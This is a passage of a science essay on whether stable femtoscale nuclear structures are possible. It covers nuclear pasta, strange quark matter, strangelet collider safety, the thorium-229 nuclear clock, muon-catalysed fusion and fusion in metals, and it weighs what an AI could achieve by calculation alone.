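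He offered other candidates, such as particles of more than three quarks, "glueballs" made only of gluons, and chains that might form in a cooling plasma of quarks and gluons. Experimenters have since found particles with four and five quarks, but all of them decay almost at once. *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* mentions two more of his ideas, microscopic black holes and condensates of squarks. A black hole one femtometre in radius would have a mass of nearly 700 million tonnes. Squarks are hypothetical, and searches at the Large Hadron Collider have not found them. Goertzel preferred degenerate matter, the dense material of neutron stars, and hoped somebody could give it shapes like Bolonkin's.

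### Why nucleons form drops

The comparison with nanotubes is Bolonkin's best argument. Nanotubes and diamond both last indefinitely, although neither is carbon's lowest-energy form. They last because carbon atoms are heavy and their bonds are strong. Confining a carbon atom to within a hundredth of a nanometre of its place gives it about 0.02 eV of quantum kinetic energy, far less than the several electronvolts needed to break one of its bonds, so the atom stays in place.

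Confining a nucleon to a space of 1 fm takes 21 MeV, far more than the 2.2 MeV that binds a proton and a neutron together. Nucleons therefore cannot stay in a fixed row, and a nucleus behaves much more like a liquid than a solid.

Bolonkin's own figures also suggest that the string would be unstable. He took the average bond between neighbouring nucleons to be 2 MeV. Each nucleon in a string has two neighbours and shares each bond, so the binding energy is about 2 MeV per nucleon, compared with 7 MeV in a helium-4 nucleus. A string of alternating protons and neutrons could therefore release about 5 MeV per nucleon by bunching into helium nuclei. He expected tension in the string, which he estimated at 30 newtons, to prevent this, but shortening the string by a femtometre against that force takes only 0.19 MeV.

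He also underestimated the tension, because he added up only the forces on the proton at the end. At the middle of the string, every proton on one side repels every proton on the other, and the total force keeps growing as the string gets longer. With his numbers, the repulsion in a line of about 2,500 protons, 4 picometres long, would exceed 600 newtons, the greatest nuclear attraction he allowed, and the line would break. Electrons could cancel some of the repulsion, as he suggested, but they would also cancel the tension that keeps the string straight.

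One of his conditions for stability is that no sphere of 3 fm radius contains more than about 240 nucleons. At ordinary nuclear density such a sphere contains about 16, so any structure at that density meets the condition.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with a background in physics, tested thicker rods with the liquid-drop model, which treats a nucleus as a drop of electrically charged liquid. The model is nearly as old as nuclear physics and reproduces the binding energies of most nuclei to within about one per cent. In it, nucleons deep inside the liquid are bound by about 16 MeV each, and those at the surface by less because they have fewer neighbours. The missing energy acts as a surface tension σ of about 1 MeV per square femtometre. For a rod of radius R containing n nucleons per cubic femtometre, the cost is

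surface energy per nucleon ≈ 2σ / nR

With n = 0.14 and R = 3 fm, this is nearly 5 MeV. For a string 1 fm in radius it would be about 14 MeV, almost all of the binding energy, although the model is unreliable for a string this thin.

A thin stream of water from a tap breaks into drops because drops have less surface area, and a nuclear rod would do the same. A ripple in a liquid cylinder grows if it is longer than the circumference, which is 19 fm for this rod. The fastest-growing ripple divides the rod into drops of a little over 100 nucleons, about the size of a silver nucleus. Their surface energy is about 3.8 MeV per nucleon, about 1 MeV less than the rod's. The classical formula gives a growth time of about 6 × 10⁻²² seconds for this ripple.

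Unlike the particles of a classical liquid, nucleons fill energy levels in groups called shells. Well-filled shells can add several MeV to a nucleus's total binding energy. This extra binding lets some rapidly spinning nuclei briefly be twice as long as they are wide. But a rod of nuclear matter would release about 100 MeV for every 100 nucleons by breaking up, far more than shells usually contribute.

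Electric repulsion also makes a rod less stable. If half of the nucleons are protons, repulsion reduces the binding of a bare rod 100 fm long by about 5 MeV per nucleon, and every tenfold increase in length reduces it by about 3 MeV more. The short rod would still be bound tightly enough not to fly apart into single nucleons, but not tightly enough to keep from breaking into nuclei. At a length of several picometres, the repulsion would outweigh the binding unless electrons settled close enough to cancel the repulsion.

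### Holding an unstable shape in place

Omohundro also suggested that continual correction might overcome his own objection by preserving a structure that would otherwise collapse. The principle works in other settings. Some aerodynamically unstable fighter aircraft stay in the air because a computer adjusts their controls many times a second, and physicists use oscillating electric fields to trap single ions that no constant electric field could hold.

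A controller for the nuclear rod would have to detect each ripple and push it back within about 6 × 10⁻²² seconds. A fast transistor takes about a picosecond to switch, which is more than a billion times too long. Light travels only about 170 fm in the available time, so the sensor and actuator would have to be much closer to the rod than an atom's electrons usually are to its nucleus. They would have to be made of nuclear matter too, and something would have to stabilise them as well.

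The ion trap needs no sensor, because its field oscillates at a fixed rate whatever the ion does. A similar field could stabilise the rod only if it oscillated considerably faster than the ripples grow. Ten times faster corresponds to gamma rays of about 12 MeV, and removing a nucleon from a nucleus takes only about 8 MeV, so the field would break pieces off the rod. Dynamic stabilisation seems to require femtotechnology that already works, so it could not help build the first such technology, although the estimate of the growth time is rough and a cleverer scheme may exist.

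### Neutron stars and nuclear pasta

Replacing protons with neutrons would reduce the repulsion, but neutrons alone do not bind, either in pairs or in larger numbers. Calculations put the energy of pure neutron matter at ordinary nuclear density about 16 MeV per neutron above that of the same neutrons far apart. In a neutron star, gravity holds the matter together. Without gravity, it would expand and release nearly 20 times as much energy per kilogram as uranium fission.

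Goertzel's degenerate matter would therefore need a container. The pressure of neutron matter at ordinary nuclear density is about 4 × 10³² pascals. The highest steady pressure physicists have produced is about 10¹² pascals, by squeezing tiny samples between diamonds. No container made of atoms could withstand neutron matter's pressure, because its own atoms would collapse first. Bolonkin believed that degenerate matter survives at the surface of neutron stars, where the pressure is zero, but astrophysicists expect to find ordinary nuclei there, mostly iron.

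Deeper down, neutron stars probably contain something like Bolonkin's rods and sheets. In 1983, Geoffrey Ravenhall, Christopher Pethick and James Wilson calculated how nuclei change shape as pressure squeezes them together. Surface tension favours a few large drops, while electric repulsion favours many small ones. At low density, round nuclei give the lowest combined energy. Near the bottom of the star's crust, at very roughly half the density of a nucleus, the nuclei almost touch, and merging reduces their total surface. They merge first into rods, then into sheets, and at still higher density into nuclear matter with tube-shaped holes and finally round ones. Physicists named these phases nuclear pasta, after spaghetti and lasagne.

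Matthew Caplan, Andre Schneider and Charles Horowitz simulated how nuclear pasta stretches and shears in 2018, and concluded that it may be the strongest material in the universe. Nobody has observed it directly, but the theory behind it is fairly conventional. So nuclear matter can take the shapes that Bolonkin drew if it is under a pressure of several times 10³¹ pascals and surrounded by a gas of neutrons and electrons. If a piece were brought to Earth, the neutrons would escape and the rods would break up into ordinary nuclei.

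### Short-lived structures and superheavy nuclei

Experimenters have made a few nuclear structures that are not single drops. In 1960, Allan Bromley and colleagues at Chalk River in Canada collided carbon nuclei and saw signs that two of them could stick together briefly without merging, like the atoms in a molecule. Since then physicists have found similar "nuclear molecules" of other light nuclei. In 2022, experimenters reported a fleeting cluster of four neutrons. The lifetime τ of such a state follows from Γ, the spread in its measured energy:

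τ = ħ / Γ

A spread of 0.1 MeV, typical of carbon molecules, gives about 7 × 10⁻²¹ seconds.

| Structure | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|
| First excited state of a nucleon | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ s |
| Cluster of four neutrons | 4 × 10⁻²² s |
| Rod of 3 fm radius (estimate) | 6 × 10⁻²² s |
| Molecule of two carbon nuclei | 7 × 10⁻²¹ s |
| Oganesson-294 (element 118) | about 10⁻³ s |
| Flerovium-289 (element 114) | a few seconds |

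The last two entries are superheavy nuclei, which shells keep together and which would split at once if they were simple liquid drops. Theorists expect the shell effect to be strongest near 184 neutrons and somewhere between 110 and 126 protons, a region called the island of stability. Measured half-lives support the idea. Copernicium (element 112) with 165 neutrons has a half-life of less than a millisecond, but with 173 neutrons it has a half-life of about half a minute. Nobody has yet made a superheavy nucleus with 184 neutrons, and laboratories produce the known ones a few atoms at a time.

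The predicted half-lives vary widely. In 1972, Emil Fiset and Rayford Nix calculated about 2.5 billion years for an isotope of element 110. More recent calculations mostly give minutes to centuries for the longest-lived nuclei. The predictions differ so much because a nucleus splits by quantum tunnelling through an energy barrier, and the rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height. With typical values for the barrier's shape, an error of 1 MeV in the height changes the half-life by a factor of about 500 to 300,000. The total binding energy of such a nucleus is about 2,000 MeV, so theorists must calculate a small difference between large energies very accurately.

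A long-lived superheavy element would be valuable to chemists and perhaps to engineers, but each of its nuclei would still be a single drop of nuclear matter whose shape no one could choose.

### Strange quark matter

Strange quark matter is the most serious candidate for a new kind of stable nuclear matter. Arnold Bodmer described a version of it in 1971, and Hidezumi Terazawa and Edward Witten later developed the idea independently. Its quarks would move freely through the whole lump instead of grouping into nucleons, and about a third of them would be strange quarks, a heavier relative of the down quark.

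Adding a heavier kind of quark can lower the energy of a lump of quarks because two identical quarks cannot share a state. In a lump of up and down quarks, the lowest states are full, so the remaining quarks must occupy higher-energy states. A third kind of quark has its own set of low states to fill. Turning some down quarks into strange ones makes the lump more stable if filling those low states saves more energy than the strange quark's extra mass adds, which is about 95 MeV per quark.

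Iron is the usual point of comparison. According to *QCD landscape?* (2009), the energy per nucleon is 938.8 MeV for hydrogen, 931.5 for carbon-12 and 930.4 for iron-56. Guerrini, Pagliara and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence of strange quark stars and neutron stars*, state the Bodmer–Witten condition as

E / A < 930 MeV

where A is the number of quarks divided by three, so that it counts nucleons in ordinary matter. If a large lump of strange matter meets this condition at zero pressure, all ordinary nuclei are only temporarily stable.

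Ordinary nuclei would still last far longer than the universe has existed. A few strange quarks would raise a nucleus's energy, so it could convert to strange matter only if many of its quarks became strange at once, and each change requires the weak force. *Strange Quark Matter and Compact Stars* estimates that a nucleus with six or more nucleons would survive for more than 10⁶⁰ years.

Small lumps of strange quark matter, called strangelets, are less stable than large ones because a larger share of their quarks is near the surface. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2025) puts the smallest stable size at a baryon number (A) between 50 and 200, depending on the model. In a model from *Compact dwarfs made of light-quark nuggets* (2024), strangelets become more stable than iron at A = 120.

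In *Quark matter may not be strange*, Holdom, Ren and Zhang (2017) proposed an alternative to strange matter in which the stable matter contains only up and down quarks. Physicists usually dismiss this possibility because ordinary nuclei are already made of up and down quarks. They could decay into such matter without a slow weak conversion, and should already have done so. Holdom and colleagues answered that it may be stable only above A ≈ 300, which is larger than any known nucleus. The smallest stable size was about 320 in one of their two example models and 450 in the other. They suggested that experimenters might make such matter by fusing heavy elements, although supplying enough neutrons would be difficult.

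The estimate is based on how particles called mesons respond to a dense gas of quarks. Other models give a different result. In both models that *Scaling and universality in strange quark stars* (2025) examines, strange matter has less energy than up-down matter wherever either could be stable, so up-down matter is never the most stable form.

There are other proposals besides strange matter. *Abnormal Dense and Dilute Nuclear Systems* (Kolomeitsev and Voskresensky, 2025) reviews half a century of ideas about unusually dense nuclei. In 1971 Arkady Migdal suggested that a condensate of pions might hold such nuclei together, and in 1974 Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick proposed a state in which nucleons become almost massless. These ideas helped inspire the first experiments that collided heavy nuclei at high energy. Kolomeitsev and Voskresensky report that nothing in the collision data so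 far requires abnormal nuclei, but note that the colliding matter may be too hot for such nuclei to survive.

Even if strange matter exists, it may be no easier to shape than ordinary nuclear matter, because its surface tension may be higher, which would pull a rod into drops more strongly. Holdom and colleagues estimate the surface tension of up-down matter at about 19 MeV per square femtometre, roughly 20 times the value for nuclei. Guerrini and colleagues calculated that, in their combination of models, strange matter needs a surface tension of at least 67 MeV per square femtometre for a typical neutron star to survive its hot early stage without converting to strange matter. Some theorists think that quark matter has a crystalline phase, which might be rigid enough to keep a shape, but nobody has shown that it could do so in a small lump at zero pressure.

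Strange matter would be more promising as a fuel. A stable lump could absorb neutrons, releasing energy each time, and Holdom and colleagues point out that this could continue indefinitely. The lump would need no moving parts or particular shape, but nobody has a piece of stable quark matter to start with.

### Why calculation cannot decide

Whether strange matter meets the 930 MeV condition depends on QCD, but the sign problem keeps physicists from solving the theory for matter this dense, so they use simplified models. The most common is the bag model, in which quarks move freely inside a region that takes a fixed energy B per unit volume to create.

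If the quarks have no mass, the energy per nucleon in this model is proportional to B^(1/4). *Deformed Compact Objects in General Relativity and Modified Gravity* (2026) gives 829 MeV as a typical result for strange matter, which corresponds to B^(1/4) = 145 MeV and is about 100 MeV less than for up-down matter. A much smaller B would make up-down matter more stable than nuclei. The energy of strange matter rises to 930 MeV at B^(1/4) ≈ 163 MeV and to 972 MeV at 170 MeV. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* gives the commonly used range as 145 to 170 MeV. With massless quarks, strange matter is therefore stable in most of this range but unstable above about 163 MeV. Including the strange quark's mass makes it less stable.

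The meson model of Holdom and colleagues has the same weakness. When they varied its parameters within limits set by experiment, the energy per nucleon of large lumps ranged from about 875 to 960 MeV.

*Cold Quark Matter* (2009) uses a calculation closer to QCD itself, expanding the theory as a series of corrections. Because the series has only a few terms, the result depends on the renormalisation scale, a number with no physical meaning that would make no difference if theorists could add up all the terms. With the terms they have, strange matter is stable only for comparatively large values of the scale, unless the quarks form pairs that lower the energy.

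To predict reliably whether strange matter is stable, a calculation must find its energy per baryon to within one or two per cent, and perhaps much more accurately if the true value is close to 930 MeV. The first lattice calculation to give a convincing mass for a single nucleon had an error of about 3.5 per cent. A superintelligence that found a way around the sign problem for dense matter could settle the question without an experiment. This is probably the best opportunity for pure calculation in the subject, although the result might be that strange matter is not stable.

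### Searches and collider safety

Experimenters search for strangelets by looking for particles with an unusually low ratio of charge to mass. The charges of equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks cancel, so a strangelet would have much less charge than a nucleus of the same mass. *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions* describes an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that fired gold nuclei at heavy targets and sampled about 30 billion of the most direct collisions. The experiment found no strangelets up to a mass number of 100. This implies that at most about one in 100 million such collisions produces a strangelet that lives at least 50 nanoseconds.

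Stable structures of nuclear matter may already exist in nature. If dense stars consist of strange matter, their collisions could scatter small pieces of it, called strangelets, through space as cosmic rays, and the Moon's surface would have collected them for billions of years. *Snowmass Cosmic Frontiers 6 (CF6) Working Group Summary* (2013) mentions a search for strangelets in 15 grams of lunar soil from Apollo 11. The team used an accelerator to sort the soil's atoms by mass and charge, and reported in 2009 that it had found no strangelets. It ruled out concentrations above about 1 in 10¹⁶ for strangelets with the charge of oxygen. Physics Today's *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (2009) quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek as saying that "the theoretical case for them is pretty shaky".

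The lunar search covered only masses from 42 to 70, and in many models strangelets are unstable below a mass of 100 or more. In *Strangelets, Nuclearites, Q-balls*, Madsen considers their stability an open question for experiment and observation. One hint in favour of stability is an object in the supernova remnant HESS J1731−347 that seems to have only about three quarters of the Sun's mass. Guerrini and colleagues suggest that it could be a quark star, because astronomers know of no reliable way for a neutron star to form with less than about 1.17 solar masses. The measured mass depends on uncertain assumptions about the star's distance and atmosphere.

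Strangelets became a public worry in 1999. Scientific American recounts that a reader asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new collider at Brookhaven, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Wilczek's reply dismissed the black hole but mentioned that the collisions might produce strangelets, and newspapers took up the story. People feared that a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched. Years later, IFLScience's *No, Particle Accelerators Are Not Going To Shrink The Earth* quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had described this as a possibility "under some hypotheses", one that would leave the Earth a dense ball about 100 metres across.

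Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risk. They could not calculate whether strangelets are stable, so they relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and heavy nuclei from space have struck it for billions of years at energies comparable to the collider's. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form. The reviewers also explained that a strangelet would need a negative charge to be dangerous, because a positively charged one repels nuclei, and that most models predict a positive charge.

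The lunar evidence has a gap because anything produced when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus keeps moving fast and might break up before it stops. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz closed most of this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions produced strangelets, some would be slow enough for stars to collect, and the stars would explode far more often than astronomers observe. The physicist Adrian Kent later argued that the early reviews had not shown the remaining risk to be small enough, given what was at stake.

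A 2008 review for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN added results from collisions at Brookhaven. The collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a very hot gas, in which large, loosely bound lumps are very unlikely to form. The Large Hadron Collider produces even hotter matter, so the reviewers expected it to make strangelets less often. For the same reason, colliders are a poor way to make strange matter for technology.

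As with Hoyle's state of carbon, existing data could help answer the question only because the equivalent of an experiment had already occurred in nature, in this case an enormous number of times.

### Converting quarks into lighter particles

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a "sphalerizer", an engine that would compress and heat ordinary matter until the quarks in its protons and neutrons turned into antileptons, such as positrons. In every process observed so far, the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks has stayed the same. But the accepted theory of particle physics allows nine quarks to turn into three antileptons at extremely high energy by passing through a sphaleron, an unstable arrangement of the fields behind the weak force. The engine could release most of its fuel's mass as energy, compared with about 0.7 per cent for the fusion of hydrogen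 into helium.

The obstacle is an energy barrier of about 9 TeV, or 9 million MeV. The three nucleons that contain the nine quarks have a mass-energy of about 2,800 MeV, so each conversion must first concentrate more than 3,000 times the energy of its fuel in a region much smaller than a nucleon. Tunnelling through the barrier is possible in theory, but the usual estimate of the rate contains a factor of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Matter would cross the barrier freely only at about 10¹⁵ degrees, a temperature that was last common a tiny fraction of a second after the Big Bang.

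The Large Hadron Collider reaches more than 13 TeV per collision, though each quark carries only part of that energy. A search for sphalerons by its CMS experiment, published in 2018, found none. Tegmark's engine would not need a stable femtoscale structure, but it would have to hold matter at about 100 million times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Nobody knows how to build a container that could do this.

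## Acting on nuclei with ordinary equipment

An AI with a complete and correct design for a nuclear device would still need something that can join, split or excite nuclei, because running a program does none of these. A program changes voltages that give electrons about 1 electronvolt (eV) each, while reaching most excited states of nuclei takes thousands to millions of eV.

One volt across 10 nanometres of a chip makes an electric field of 100 million volts per metre. This is strong by everyday standards, but a proton crossing a nucleus 10 fm wide in that field would gain only a millionth of an electronvolt. At 80 °C the typical thermal energy is 0.03 eV, and the chance that heat has lifted a given nucleus to a state at 1 keV is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. A data centre weighing 100,000 tonnes contains only about 10³³ nuclei, so heat has almost certainly not lifted any of them to such a state.

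More electricity would not help. A gigawatt data centre uses about 6 × 10²⁷ eV every second, but it delivers it in portions of about 1 eV. Electrons in a chip lose their energy to nearby atoms long before they could accumulate about 1,000 eV.

Electrical equipment and chemistry have weak effects on nuclei. MRI scanners use radio waves to turn the spins of hydrogen nuclei, which takes less than a millionth of an electronvolt. Chemical bonds change the decay rate of beryllium-7 by about one per cent, because its nucleus decays by capturing one of the atom's electrons. Neither effect provides a way to rearrange nucleons. Nuclei affect computers much more easily. A single alpha particle (a helium nucleus) from a radioactive impurity can free more than a million electrons in silicon and flip a stored bit.

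### Beams, neutrons and materials

Two nuclei fuse only if they come within a few femtometres of each other, and their electric charges push them apart. For light nuclei this barrier is hundreds of keV high, as Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, explain. Nuclei can tunnel through it at lower energies, with a probability of roughly

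P ≈ exp(−√(E_G / E))

where E is the energy of the collision and E_G is a constant that depends on the charges and masses. For two deuterons, the nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), E_G is 986 keV. At a collision energy of 15 keV the probability is about 1 in 3,000. At 1 eV it is about 10⁻⁴³¹.

Fusion therefore needs equipment that concentrates energy on individual particles, and some of this equipment is fairly ordinary. Hospitals treat cancer with thousands of accelerators that bring electrons to several MeV. In 2005 Brian Naranjo, James Gimzewski and Seth Putterman fused deuterium on a laboratory bench by gently warming a crystal. The crystal builds up a large voltage when its temperature changes, and they used that voltage to accelerate deuterons to more than 100 keV. The energy mismatch rules out a chip, but not every small or cheap device. Software can control such a device once somebody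 has built it and connected it to a network.

A beam is still a poor tool for making things. A strong beam of one milliampere carries about 6 × 10¹⁵ protons a second. Even if every proton converted one nucleus into the desired kind, making a gram of nuclei of mass 100 would take 11 days. In practice, most protons lose their energy to electrons in the target without reaching a nucleus, and a beam offers no control over where the new nuclei end up.

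Neutrons can enter a nucleus without being accelerated because they have no charge, but nearly all of them are bound inside other nuclei. Free neutrons have to come from a reactor, an accelerator or a radioactive source. Radioactive materials can supply particles at MeV energies without a machine, because the energy is already in their nuclei, but somebody has to produce or buy the material.

### Thorium-229, the nucleus a laser can reach

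A tabletop laser can excite the nucleus of thorium-229. This nucleus has 90 protons and 139 neutrons, and its unpaired neutron can occupy either of two orbits with almost the same energy. The higher state is a nuclear isomer, a long-lived excited state, only 8.4 eV above the ground state. In *The 229Th Isomer*, Lu, Zhao and Zhou (2026) count more than 2,600 isomeric states among some 3,400 known kinds of nucleus, and this is the only one such lasers can reach.

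Physicists had been measuring gamma rays from uranium-233, which decays into thorium-229, since the 1940s without noticing the isomer. In 1976 L. A. Kroger and C. W. Reich inferred its existence from thorium-229's other energy levels, which fitted together only if a second series of levels began within about 100 eV of the ground state. They could not observe the isomer directly because their detector could not separate energies closer than about 450 eV.

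Finding the energy accurately enough for a laser took another 48 years. Lu and colleagues list the measurements, which include these:

| Year | Method | Energy of the isomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Gamma rays from uranium-233 | Below about 100 eV |
| 1990 | Gamma rays, reanalysed | −1 ± 4 eV |
| 1994 | Gamma rays, more lines | 3.5 ± 1.0 eV |
| 2007 | Gamma rays, much sharper detector | 7.6 ± 0.5 eV |
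| 2019 | Electrons ejected by the decaying isomer | 8.28 ± 0.17 eV |
| 2023 | Light from the isomer in crystals | 8.338 ± 0.024 eV |
| 2024 | Laser excitation | 8.35574 ± 0.00003 eV |
| 2024 | Comparison with an atomic clock | 8.355733554021 ± 0.000000000008 eV |

The 1994 value was wrong by nearly five times its stated error, and it misled experimenters. Derevianko, Elwell and Hudson (2026), in *Colloquium*, recount that in 1997 one team reported light from uranium-233 samples at 3.5 eV, where they expected it, and another team soon agreed. In 1999 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the light faded when they pumped out the air, because alpha particles from the uranium had been making nitrogen glow. Measurements with the detector used in 2007 put the energy in the far ultraviolet, which air absorbs, so the earlier searches for light could not have succeeded. A 2012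 claim from Los Alamos also failed, because it implied a half-life of about six hours and the isomer lasts only minutes in such crystals.

In 2005 a reanalysis of the 1994 measurements, with better statistics and a newer model of the decays, raised the estimated energy to 5.5 ± 1.0 eV, which was closer but still almost three eV too low. A laser search based on that estimate would have started at the wrong wavelengths. In 1996 Eugene Tkalya and colleagues had estimated that a search would need about 100 seconds of exposure at each wavelength and would take years to cover the range.

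A group in Munich made the first undisputed detection of the isomer in 2016 by catching electrons that its decay had knocked out of thorium atoms. An experiment at CERN then narrowed the range of possible energies enough to make a laser search practical. In 2024 a German and Austrian team used a laser to excite thorium nuclei in a calcium fluoride crystal, and a group in Los Angeles soon did the same in a different crystal. Later that year a team in Colorado measured the transition's frequency to 12 digits.

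By 2026 physicists had built working nuclear clocks. *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (2026) describes a stand-alone device in Vienna, and *A nuclear clock synchronized to 229Th* (2026) describes another. Both keep a laser in step with the thorium nucleus. Lu and colleagues report that one of the two systems ran continuously for a day.

### Why theory could not supply the number

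When the neutron changes orbit, the electrical energy of the nucleus changes by one amount and the energy from the strong force changes by almost exactly the opposite amount:

ΔE = ΔE_electric + ΔE_strong ≈ 8.4 eV

Lu and colleagues describe this as a near-cancellation of MeV-scale contributions and conclude that no current theory can predict the result accurately enough. *On the Structure of the Nuclear-Clock Isotope 229Th Beyond Quadratic Order* (2026) reports that experimenters cannot measure the two parts separately either, and cites earlier estimates of around 100 keV for the electrical part.

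Even the electrical part is a small difference between larger numbers. *Fine-structure constant sensitivity of the Th-229 nuclear clock transition* (2024) calculates it from measured changes in the size and shape of the nucleus. The change in size contributes −0.154 MeV and the change in shape +0.203 MeV, which leaves 0.049 ± 0.019 MeV. The uncertainty alone is more than 2,000 times the energy of the isomer. The calculation also relied on measurements of the isomer, so nobody could have done it this way before experimenters found the isomer.

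Models can reproduce a very low energy once physicists know to look for one. *Sensitivity of the 229mTh clock transition to the fine-structure constant* (2026) brings the isomer's calculated energy below 1 keV by giving the nucleus a slight pear shape and fine-tuning how strongly nucleons pair up. But 1 keV is still about 120 times the actual energy, and the result is not a prediction because the model was tuned to a known answer.

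Theory was much better as a guide to where experimenters should look and what they should expect. In a standard model of deformed nuclei, the energies of the neutron's two orbits cross at nearly the shape of thorium-229, which explains why they are close. Theorists also predicted that the isomer would survive in an insulating crystal but would decay within microseconds in a neutral atom by ejecting an electron. The Munich group measured a half-life of about seven microseconds for that decay. But an early prediction of the isomer's magnetic strength was too small by a factor of five.

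A more capable AI might have rejected the false sightings and chosen the right crystals sooner, but it could not have calculated the laser's wavelength without a theory of nuclei thousands of times more accurate than today's. Thorium-229 also still requires purpose-built lasers that produce light at 148 nanometres, and the isotope itself comes mainly from a limited stock of uranium-233. The laser only moves the nucleus between two of its natural states, without adding, removing or positioning any nucleons.

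Electronics and nuclei can be closely connected when their energies match, as they do in thorium-229. In 2025 experimenters excited thorium nuclei in a thin layer of thorium oxide and detected the electrons that the nuclei ejected as they decayed. Derevianko and colleagues expect that this could lead to a clock whose nuclear signal is an electric current. They know of no other nucleus with a similar state and expect none. The nearest alternative they mention, scandium-45, has an isomer at 12.4 keV, and exciting it took an X-ray laser driven by a large accelerator.

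### Muon-catalysed fusion

Fusion at low temperature is possible if something other than heat brings the nuclei together. A muon, a heavy relative of the electron, can do this. *External-Field-Assisted Muon Reactivation in Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (2026) explains that when a muon replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, the molecule shrinks about 200-fold, bringing the nuclei close enough to tunnel through the barrier quickly. Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated in 1989 that fusion in an ordinary deuterium molecule would take around 10⁶³ seconds. In a muonic molecule of deuterium and tritium (a heavier form of hydrogen), it takes about 10⁻¹² seconds.

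Charles Frank in Britain and Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union proposed the idea in the late 1940s. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley came across the effect in 1956, in photographs of particle tracks, without knowing about the prediction. Of all the exceptions to the energy mismatch, this one best supports the idea that reasoning can predict an effect before experiments find it. Frank and Sakharov needed only the muon's mass and charge and the rules of quantum mechanics. But they knew about muons because physicists had discovered them in cosmic rays about ten years earlier.

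The muon usually comes free after each fusion and can cause another. Two things stop it. It decays after 2.2 microseconds on average, and it sometimes sticks to the helium nucleus that the fusion produces. If λ_μ is the muon's decay rate, λ_c the rate at which it causes fusions, and ω the chance of sticking each time, the average number of fusions X is given by

1/X = λ_μ/λ_c + ω

Experiments at Los Alamos in the 1980s reached about 150 fusions per muon. *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* (2026) takes ω, the chance that a muon sticks to the helium nucleus produced by a fusion, to be 0.45%, and calculates that these fusions returned about 53% of the energy used to make the muon. Breaking even would take about 284 fusions at 17.6 MeV each, or about 5,000 MeV per muon. At that sticking rate, muons could not average more than 222 fusions each even if they never decayed. If they never stuck but still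 decayed, they would average about 460 fusions each and return 1.6 times the energy used to make them.

*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) says the Los Alamos experiments roughly reached "physics break-even", but it measures break-even against the energy equivalent of the muon's mass. That is 106 MeV, a small fraction of the energy accelerators use to make a muon.

Sticking is a problem an AI could usefully work on. *External-Field-Assisted Muon Reactivation in Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* sets out the conditions under which an applied field might free stuck muons, and a better theorist might find a practical way to meet those conditions. The muons would still have to come from an accelerator.

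### Fusion in metals

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced fusion heat by using an electric current to pack deuterium into palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. If they had been right, fusion would have required only a battery, a metal rod and a jar of heavy water. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported that it had found no evidence of the effect after several years of careful attempts.

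Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, who was part of that team, later led a similar-sounding experiment that works differently. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes the apparatus as a bench-top particle accelerator combined with an electrochemical reactor. The accelerator fires deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. On the other side of the target, an electrochemical cell pushes in more deuterium. According to UBC, one volt has the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure. The researchers reported in *Nature* that the added deuterium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

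The preprint *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium* correctly presents this as an effect of eV-scale chemistry on MeV-scale nuclear reactions, but the chemistry only supplied more targets, and the energy came from the accelerator. Karahadian and colleagues give the lowest collision energy in the experiment as 15 keV. Nature Asia reports that the device produced about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for 15 watts of input. Physics World considers it unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

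At much lower energies, from 6.5 keV down to 0.25 keV, Karahadian and colleagues got results that are harder to explain. The fusion rate should fall exponentially as the beam slows down, but below about 2 keV it stopped falling in both palladium and titanium. At the lowest energies, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate expected for bare nuclei. Electrons in a metal partly screen the charges of the nuclei from each other, but the usual model of this screening does not fit the results.

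The factor of 10¹⁸ is large mainly because the expected rate is almost zero. The detector's background was about 0.007 counts an hour, and the weakest signals were about 15 times higher, which works out to only one to three protons in a run of 12 to 24 hours. When Karahadian and colleagues turned the beam off and left the electrochemical cell on, they saw no fusion above background. The results appeared in July 2026, so other groups have had little time to check them.

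The extra fusion in metals has competing explanations. *Crystal Lattice Defects in Deuterated Zr* attributes the effect in very clean zirconium partly to ordinary screening and partly to a resonance in the helium-4 nucleus, an energy at which two deuterons fuse unusually easily. According to *Electron Screening in Deuteron–Deuteron Reactions on a Zr Target*, adding carbon to zirconium greatly weakens the screening, while adding oxygen strengthens it. An AI might propose better explanations and materials, but so far the unexpected results in this field have come from measurement.

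The accelerator may not be necessary. Berkeley Lab (2026) advertises a method that replaces it with a radioactive source, whose alpha particles set off fusion in a metal loaded with deuterium, with no high voltage.

### The hafnium dispute

Some isomers store a lot of energy, and a small input might in principle release it. The best-known candidate is an isomer of hafnium-178 that stores 2.4 MeV and has a half-life of 31 years. It lasts that long because it has very high spin, which it cannot easily lose through the decays available to it. An X-ray might raise the nucleus to a slightly higher-energy state that decays quickly, releasing far more energy than the X-ray supplied.

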